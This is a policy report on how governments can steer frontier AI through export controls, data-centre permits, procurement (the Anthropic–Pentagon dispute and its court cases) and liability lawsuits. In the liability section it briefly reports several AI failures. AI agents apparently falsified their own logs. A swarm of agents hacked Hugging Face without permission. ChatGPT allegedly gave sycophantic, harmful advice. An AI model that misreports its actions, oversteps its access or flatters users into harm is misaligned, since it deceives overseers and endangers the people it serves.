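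China's response when controls on the H200 were relaxed in 2025 suggests that they were not the main reason for its push towards its own chips. Chinese companies wanted the H200, but their government held most of the chips at the border and told companies to prefer Chinese processors for running models. China had also been pursuing self-reliance in chips well before 2022. The controls probably made that policy more urgent, but relaxing them came too late to reverse it.

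### Data centres: permits, power and votes

An American developer building a data centre usually needs the local government's permission, an environmental permit for the generators and a connection to the electricity grid. A refusal of any of these can stop the project, whatever the developer plans to train. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, and voters elsewhere passed ballot measures in November that add restrictions.

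Evidence from earlier restrictions suggests that they mostly move construction elsewhere. Singapore held back new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and much of the building shifted across the border to Johor, Malaysia, where land and power were also cheaper. A developer can sometimes stay where it is and generate its own power instead of relying on the grid. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its data centre before the county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

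But moving takes time, and a developer whose site opens a year late can lose its lead. Limits would cut total capacity if many places adopted them at once, or if the remaining sites had no power to spare. The November measures are too recent to tell whether they are reducing capacity or only moving it. Limits are also an imprecise safety tool, because a county cannot easily tell a data centre that trains frontier models from one that stores photographs. Most opposition concerns electricity bills, water and noise, so a developer that pays for its own power might satisfy voters without changing its models.

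Federal lawmakers are mainly trying to settle who pays the costs that data centres create. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct the energy regulator to protect other customers from data centres' costs, according to Crowell & Moring. A separate House bill would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure.

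Governments can also use permits to collect information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That could help American officials find diverted chips, if Malaysia shares the records.

### Investment and visas

The United States screens foreign investment in its own companies and, more recently, American investment in Chinese technology. A law that President Trump signed in December 2025 wrote the rules on outbound investment into statute. American investors must notify the Treasury of some AI deals and cannot make others. According to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), the law extends the rules from China to five more countries, including Russia and Iran, and gives the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations, which puts the deadline in March 2027.

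Applying these rules requires deciding what counts as an AI company. In May 2025 Semafor reported that the Treasury was questioning the venture-capital firm Benchmark about its investment in Manus, an AI-agent start-up with Chinese founders. Manus had built its product largely on other companies' models, so it was debatable whether the rules covered it. Under the new law, an investor can ask the Treasury for a non-binding opinion before a deal.

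Visa rules affect who can work at an AI developer. In April 2025 the United States refused permanent residence to Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI who had lived in the country for 12 years. She planned to keep working for the company from Vancouver, so the refusal would change her location but not her employer. A government that wants to slow a foreign rival should be wary of visa refusals that could send it experienced staff.

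### Controls on inputs against the five tests

BIS has firm legal authority over chips that companies ship abroad. Its claim over rented computing is weaker, because its earlier advice on remote use also exempted renting out computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The agency now says its 2023 rules already prohibited such services for Chinese companies. A data-centre operator could use the earlier advice against the agency in court, though the AI Overwatch Act might remove the problem.

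Licence applications give officials detailed information about planned sales but much less about where chips end up. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking chips' locations untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tracking software. An independent check would be more reliable, since Nvidia profits from the sales it would be monitoring.

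BIS can issue a rule without public notice or comment, so it can act within days once officials agree, though reaching agreement can take far longer. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the November rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

The United States has strong leverage over chip sellers while demand exceeds supply, because a company with a long queue of buyers has less reason to fight a control. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, but Nvidia expected to sell the chips to other customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The United States has less leverage over China, which can refuse the chips it is offered and respond with its own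 restrictions.

Most of these rules have not lasted well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and never enforced it. BIS also suspended for a year a rule that extended some Entity List restrictions to companies' affiliates (BIS, 2025). The effects of such rules can outlast them. The data centres in Johor stayed there after Singapore ended its pause, and a Chinese developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia when a licence becomes available.

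## Using public money and the government's role as a customer

When a government buys or funds AI, officials can decide whom to pay and on what terms, usually without a new law. In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to use its position as a customer to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the dispute was still in court in November.

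### Three ways to spend

In the United States, Congress approves spending and can attach conditions to it, while the executive branch chooses the suppliers and recipients. A president can stop the government from buying from a company but can't spend money that Congress hasn't provided.

The most direct method is a contract, in which an agency buying access to a model can demand security measures, incident reports or a promise not to train on the agency's data. Officials draft most of these terms, within purchasing rules Congress has set.

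Governments can attach conditions to grants. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress offered money for chip factories but barred recipients from substantially expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The executive can add its own demands. In August 2025 Intel gave the government a stake of about 10% in return for $8.9 billion that earlier officials had awarded it. Frontier developers raise far more than that from private investors, so grant conditions mostly affect chipmakers, universities and states. The administration, for example, made broadband money for states conditional on their AI laws.

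Governments can also pay for research and computing directly. Legislators set the budget, and science agencies normally choose the projects.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years and made similar awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while those limits were in place.

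That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic refused the two uses for different reasons. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, a technical judgement that could change with a better model. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough.

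The government mainly argued that elected authorities, not a supplier, should decide what the military may lawfully do. Mondaq summarises this as a claim that accountability for military conduct runs through Congress, the courts and the chain of command. The government also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

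This is a good argument about who should set military policy, but it doesn't follow that a particular company has to supply the tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. An "any lawful use" clause also gives Congress less control than the argument implies, because where Congress has not legislated, the executive's lawyers largely decide what is lawful. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to restrict autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Passing it would settle the question through elected representatives, but Congress has not done so.

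OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the day the talks with Anthropic broke down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected nearly the same two principles. According to Mondaq, OpenAI relied on technical safeguards and on having its staff work alongside officials, whereas Anthropic wanted contractual prohibitions. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo. If the protections were similar, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's control over them.

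### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because declaring a supply-chain risk implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while using the Act implied that the government couldn't do without it.

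Besides the power to demand information, the act gives the president two powers over supply:

- **Priority.** The government can make a company accept its order and fill it before other customers' orders. The Pentagon places a priority rating on hundreds of thousands of orders a year, mostly for ordinary military goods.
- **Allocation.** The government can direct materials, services and facilities to particular uses. It could perhaps reserve computing capacity for a defence project. Mondaq describes this power as largely untested since the Korean War.

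The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted it on different terms. A priority order for Claude would fit the act fairly well if the Pentagon were instead competing with other customers for computing capacity. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or orders something the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude.

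The court record suggests that officials could at first have demanded Anthropic's existing model without the two prohibitions, although Mondaq treats the threat as an attempt to make the company redesign the model. The prohibitions were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. If the model then refused some tasks because of its training, officials would have needed Anthropic to train a new one. Nothing in the act clearly lets the government order a company to design a new product, and forcing a developer to change a model's trained values might also violate the developer's freedom of speech. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court has considered either demand.

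### The ban and the designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to make the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began to stop using the company's technology within days.

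The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds from Pentagon contracts and from other companies' work on them. Hegseth relied on two statutes, one from 2010 that covers national security systems and one from 2018 that covers information technology more broadly. Anthropic had to challenge the use of each statute in a separate court, and sued in both on 9 March.

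### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the 2018 act designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
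| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic qualify? | No, open insistence on contract terms is not sabotage or subversion | Yes, restrictions trained into Claude can count as manipulating it |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
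| Result | Designation set aside, permanent injunction | Designation stands |

The statutes' different wording explains much of the split. Under the 2018 act, a risk exists if a supplier might "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its function. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions.

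The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and threatened a designation only after the dispute became public. Michael's memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. This is strong evidence that the designation was partly a punishment. But Judge Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, which look more retaliatory than the exclusion the other court considered.

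The courts also gave different weight to past refusals. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. In California, the incident that the government repeatedly cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Neither court relied on a finding that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped that claim, and that the appeals court found it enough that the company trained the model and could supply altered updates.

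Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the 2018 act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

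The majority's reading could give suppliers an odd incentive to put limits in contracts rather than in their models. It focuses on what a supplier builds into a model, so OpenAI's technical safeguards might count as manipulation more easily than a prohibition that exists only in a contract. Almost every frontier model is trained to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could perhaps designate almost any frontier developer if it found a refusal troublesome enough.

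On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it because that court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

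### What the contract was worth, and what the designation could cost

Threatening to cancel the contract gave the Pentagon very little leverage, because the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic had announced in February 2026 that its annualized revenue was about $14 billion, so the contract accounted for at most roughly 0.7% of revenue. By the end of July, when the annualized figure had reportedly passed $65 billion, the share was about 0.15%.

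The designation was more serious because it also affected other companies that use Claude. A defence contractor may have built Claude into software it sells to many customers. If the contractor cannot use Claude on Pentagon work, it has to keep that work separate, check its subcontractors and certify that it complies. Dropping Claude altogether may be cheaper. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model even for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions.

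Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's maximum annual revenue. Anthropic was seeking an injunction, so it had a reason to estimate high. It also assumed that it could do no business with defence contractors at all, but the government later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order banning such business.

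The remaining, narrower designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department, but does not bar the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly while this designation was in force, although Judge Lin's injunction blocked the broader measures from late March. A company with many civilian customers can evidently survive the narrower designation, but a start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors might not.

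The pressure still failed to get the Pentagon what it wanted. Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions during ordinary negotiations, before the ultimatum, and it kept the last two despite the threats. Other developers may have learned to be more careful, but this is hard to measure because a company that gives in quietly leaves little evidence. Anthropic warns that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

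### Standard terms for federal contracts

Negotiating separately with each developer takes time, so officials have tried to write terms that apply to all of them. Hegseth's January order set such terms for the Pentagon. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told civilian agencies to require AI suppliers to follow principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

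In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which manages shared purchasing contracts for the government, proposed a more detailed clause. Suppliers would have to let agencies use their systems for any lawful government purpose, report security incidents within 72 hours, disclose the AI they used and keep government data out of training. The agency extended the comment period into April and left the clause out of the contract update it was written for. As of April, the clause was still a proposal.

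The reporting requirement could be a useful safety measure because it would bind suppliers by contract, without new legislation from Congress. But it would cover only systems used on government work, not a developer's internal tests. The "any lawful" requirement would extend the Pentagon's position to civilian agencies and could make suppliers remove limits they had adopted for safety. The European Commission has published voluntary model clauses for public buyers of AI that focus on risk management, documentation and human oversight.

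### What public research money can still change

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. US civilian agencies have been reporting spending of roughly $3 billion a year on AI research, about 0.4% of that sum. UK AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, which the four companies would spend in a little over an hour.

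These comparisons exaggerate the gap in research, because most of the companies' money buys buildings and chips, many of which are for serving customers. But they show that a government can't expect to direct frontier development by funding a share of it. Federal research funding, which Fischer and colleagues ranked as the most likely lever in 2021, has probably lost influence over the leading companies since then.

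Public money can do more where companies have little reason to spend. A developer gains little from publishing a test that its own models fail, or from paying outsiders to examine a competitor's safeguards. Much of this work costs far less than training a frontier model. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, too few to compete with the leading developers but enough for academics to study how large open models work and how their safeguards fail.

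A government prize competition can produce useful AI tools for a fairly small sum. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran one with prizes totalling about $30 million, in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The finalists agreed to publish their tools, so hospitals and utilities could benefit without buying anything. Companies might have developed similar tools anyway, but they would have had less reason to give them away.

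Such projects depend on legislatures to fund them. California's SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### Public money against the five tests

The government has firm legal authority to choose its suppliers. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, and Anthropic never disputed that. Officials went beyond that authority when they told contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. How far officials can go in punishing a refusal depends on whether the full appeals court rehears the case.

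A government buying an AI model can test it before use and require reports afterwards through the contract. The Pentagon and its cloud providers, for example, test each new Claude model before deployment. But buying a model does not automatically let officials see the developer's internal research or unreleased models.

Officials can stop buying an AI product within hours, as several agencies did in February. Replacing it takes longer, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Research funding is slower still, because it usually has to pass through a yearly budget and a grant competition.

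The government has the most leverage over companies that sell mainly to it. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon for months over a small contract, but in June it obeyed the Commerce Department's export order within hours, when its worldwide sales of two models were at stake.

Contract terms end with the contract, and a new administration can rewrite the standard terms. The 2018 act will remain available to later defence secretaries unless Congress changes it, and they can rely on the September ruling's broad reading of it. Published research tools also outlast their funding, but a public computing centre needs new chips every few years to stay useful.

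## Suing developers for harm

Every tool described so far needs an official to act first, but a person harmed by an AI system can sue under legal rules much older than AI. Legislatures can still shape these cases by changing who may sue and what plaintiffs must prove. State attorneys general also bring their own cases, and at least eleven states had sued OpenAI by late November 2026.

### How a lawsuit changes what a company does

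A court can award damages, which make careless conduct more expensive, or issue an injunction, which orders a party to do something or stop doing it. Most cases settle first. The two sides can agree on terms that no judge would have imposed, and they often keep those terms secret.

Before an American trial, each side must also hand over relevant documents. The writers who sued Anthropic in 2024 accused it of downloading hundreds of thousands of pirated books. Court documents later indicated that it had collected more than seven million (Thubron, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*). A federal judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case brought by news publishers. The judge handling a case can directly penalise a refusal to hand over documents, whereas a congressional committee has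 to start a separate lawsuit. But judges often keep such documents confidential, so regulators may never see them.

Insurance can affect how a company behaves even if nobody has sued it. An insurer that expects to pay claims can charge more for risky conduct or insist on precautions, as insurers already do when they cover companies against hacking.

### What a negligence claim has to prove

A claimant has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises.

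Duty is hardest to establish when a user harms someone else, because American courts are reluctant to hold a company responsible for a customer's crimes. In a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

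To prove a breach, a claimant compares the company's conduct with what a reasonable developer would have done. There are few frontier developers and little settled practice, so claimants look for evidence in the company's own rules. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication before she died in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that OpenAI's published rules for its models firmly forbid reproducing copyrighted text but let users more easily override the guidance on medical advice. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the complaint states. The difference between the rules is fairly good evidence that OpenAI could have set a stricter one for medical advice, but weaker evidence that it would have worked,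 since a model has to distinguish dangerous medical advice from useful advice.

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, claimants can sometimes avoid the comparison by showing that the defendant broke a statute meant to prevent the injury. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four suits that rely on California's ban on encouraging suicide.

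Causation is easier to investigate than in a typical pollution case because chat logs show what the model wrote. But it is complicated by the user's own decision to act after reading those words. After Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide, OpenAI blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. One episode can also raise several causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg let the two estates pursue separate suits, explaining that whether the chatbot caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his.

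When an autonomous agent causes harm, there may be no user's decision between the developer's actions and the harm, which could make it easier to prove that the developer caused it. But the developer usually holds the agent's logs, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of theirs.

### What a product liability claim has to prove

Under product liability, the claimant has to show that a defect in a product caused her injury. In principle she does not need to prove that the company was careless, but many states require her to show that a safer design was available, so the parties still argue over much of what they would dispute about breach in a negligence case.

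A plaintiff first has to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using the company's chatbots, a Florida federal judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, and accounts of her ruling differ. The National Law Review says that she found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that she left the question open.

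Developers can also raise federal defences under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, and the First Amendment, which protects speech. Claimants therefore challenge a system's design rather than individual answers. In the ChatGPT cases they object to "sycophantic design", alleging that OpenAI made a system that tells users what they want to hear. This claim suits product law better than a complaint about one bad answer does, since a developer can change a general tendency through training.

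The plaintiff must also have suffered a kind of injury that the law recognizes. In December 2025, according to Mondaq, a New York federal court dismissed claims that a gambling company had caused addiction, because state law required a physical injury.

### The negligence calculation

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed an economic test of breach in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L).

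Suppose a $50 million precaution would remove a 1% chance of $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million, which is twice the cost of the precaution, so a developer that omits it is negligent. If the precaution only reduced the chance from 1% to 0.6%, it would prevent $40 million of expected harm, and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well for a new model, and two honest experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten. If the original chance were 0.1% rather than 1%, the expected harm would be $10 million and the omission would be reasonable.

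As with fines, a company may count on not having to pay. If the victims had only a 40% chance of winning in court, the expected payment would be $40 million, less than the precaution would cost.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it has, and bankruptcy costs its owners the same whether it owes twice its assets or 50 times as much. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". Take a developer with $20 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing harm:

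| Size of the harm | Expected harm | What the developer can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $200 million |

In the last row, society would gain from a precaution costing up to $10 billion, but the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer reason to spend only up to $200 million. Liability therefore deters developers least in the most harmful cases, relative to the size of the harm.

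Even the largest developers might be unable to pay damages after a catastrophe. Investors have valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, but most of that value is expected future revenue, which could disappear after such an event. Executives do have reasons other than liability to avoid a disaster.

### Compulsory insurance and punitive damages

One answer is to require developers to carry liability insurance, so that victims can draw on the insurer's money as well as the developer's. American nuclear operators have worked under such a system since 1957. Each site must have $500 million of private cover, and if that runs out, all reactor owners contribute to a shared pool. The private cover and the pool together provide about $16 billion.

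Insurers may be unable to price cover for frontier AI because they have no history of large losses to work from. A flaw in one widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 3% of the $10 billion harm in the example. Under the nuclear scheme, the law also caps the industry's liability at the size of the pool. Compulsory insurance would help liability deter larger harms, but deterrence would still fail for harms above some size.

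The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another answer in 2024. Courts would award punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident shows that the developer also risked a catastrophe too large to pay for. Suppose the developer's carelessness creates a 20% chance of such an accident and a 1% chance of the $1 trillion disaster. If a court could take all of the developer's $20 billion after the small accident, the developer would expect to lose about $4 billion that way, 20 times the amount in the table.

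The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. By that standard, an accident that cost its victim $10 million would normally lead to less than $100 million in punitive damages. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Perhaps the most serious objection is that companies would have a strong reason to hide near misses, which incident-reporting laws are meant to reveal.

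In its complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office is trying a third approach by asking the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Altman could not pay for a catastrophe either, but the prospect of losing his own money might affect his decisions more than a loss to the company would.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The largest payment so far came from a copyright case. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books but could not keep a library of pirated ones. In August the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. Another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

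If the copyright case against Anthropic had gone to trial, damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Copyright law lets owners of registered works claim between $750 and $150,000 per work without proving what they lost. The writers who sued could therefore identify whose works were copied, count the works and multiply by an amount in that range. Families who sue over a death have suffered a far more serious injury, but they have no similar way to claim damages without proving their losses.

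Anthropic must destroy the pirated files under its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, but it can keep training on books it buys. The payment equaled nearly a third of Anthropic's annualized revenue when it settled and about eight days of revenue when the judge approved the deal. Some 350 authors opted out, a number of them hoping to win more on their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). The case sets no binding precedent because no appeal court will review it. Music publishers are suing Anthropic separately for $3 billion.

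### The chatbot suits

The *Garcia* case settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. In February the San Francisco Superior Court began coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI. Private claimants have kept filing suits, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, announced three more on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. None of the ChatGPT death cases appears to have reached a verdict by late November.

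Two days earlier, eight states had sued OpenAI for misleading users about safety and creating a public nuisance. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states may be hoping for a settlement like the $18 billion one that Meta, the social media company, had already accepted over child safety. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, describes the suits against OpenAI as extending states' scrutiny from social media to AI. Oregon followed in November with a claim for at least $2 billion.

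Some states want court orders that would restrict much more than chatbots. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports a demand that OpenAI stop developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Florida asked for a temporary injunction against building new models without independent guardrails. Either order would restrict frontier development more than any American statute does. But an injunction should fit the violation, and it is hard to see why misleading parents about a chatbot would justify limits on AI research.

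### Suits over autonomous agents

On 29 September 2026, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without permission, and asks for no damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

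Hugging Face, the company that was hacked, is not a party to the lawsuit. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. California's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2023, which makes the claim more plausible. It may be harder to prove that OpenAI violated the state's anti-hacking law, which applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing until later.

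California has also sued OpenAI, partly over the same attack, according to Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*. The state can sue without showing that it lost money.

### Changes by order and changes under pressure

| Change | How it came about |
|---|---|
| Anthropic must destroy its pirated books | A settlement that a judge approved |
| OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 | The company's decision, about five weeks after the Raine family sued |
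| Character Technologies stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 | The company's decision, with several families' suits pending |
| OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model critics called too agreeable, from its consumer app in February 2026 | The company's decision, with many suits over the model pending |

None of the suits over chatbots or agents appears to have produced a court order changing how a model behaves. The timing suggests that the suits influenced the three voluntary changes, but the companies also faced bad publicity, an FTC inquiry and new state bills in the same months, so it is impossible to say how much the suits contributed. When changes are voluntary, companies can choose weak ones. Engadget reports that, according to child safety groups, users can sometimes get around the safeguards on OpenAI's teen accounts very easily.

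### Legislatures that change the liability rules

The EU has gone furthest in helping claimants. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. The directive covers only products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but developers release new models so often that it should soon cover most models in use.

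Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue its importer or representative there. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbot cases.

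Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not use it. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and normally lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A frontier developer might well rely on that defence. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue AI companies for negligence.

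California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers who publish technical details from some suits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models. Neither bill appears to have become law.

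### Lawsuits against the five tests

Courts can clearly award compensation to an identifiable person for a proven injury, but their authority over a risk that has not yet hurt anyone is much less certain. LASST therefore had to present its own staff time as the loss.

Claimants can make a developer hand over internal documents it would not volunteer, but only after they have found enough evidence to start a case. Someone harmed by a cyberattack may not know that an AI agent carried it out, let alone whose agent it was.

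Lawsuits are slow. The *Garcia* case settled almost two years after the boy's death in February 2024. A judge can grant a temporary injunction much sooner, but will want strong evidence before stopping a company's work.

Courts have the most leverage over a solvent company facing many similar claims with predictable damages, as in the authors' case. They have little over a small developer that could cause a very large loss, or over an anonymous developer that has published an open model.

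A binding ruling from a high court can last for decades, and every developer has to consider it. A settlement binds only those who sign it. A legislature can override either one for future cases. OpenAI's parental controls are less secure, because the company adopted them voluntarily and could remove them once the suits are over.

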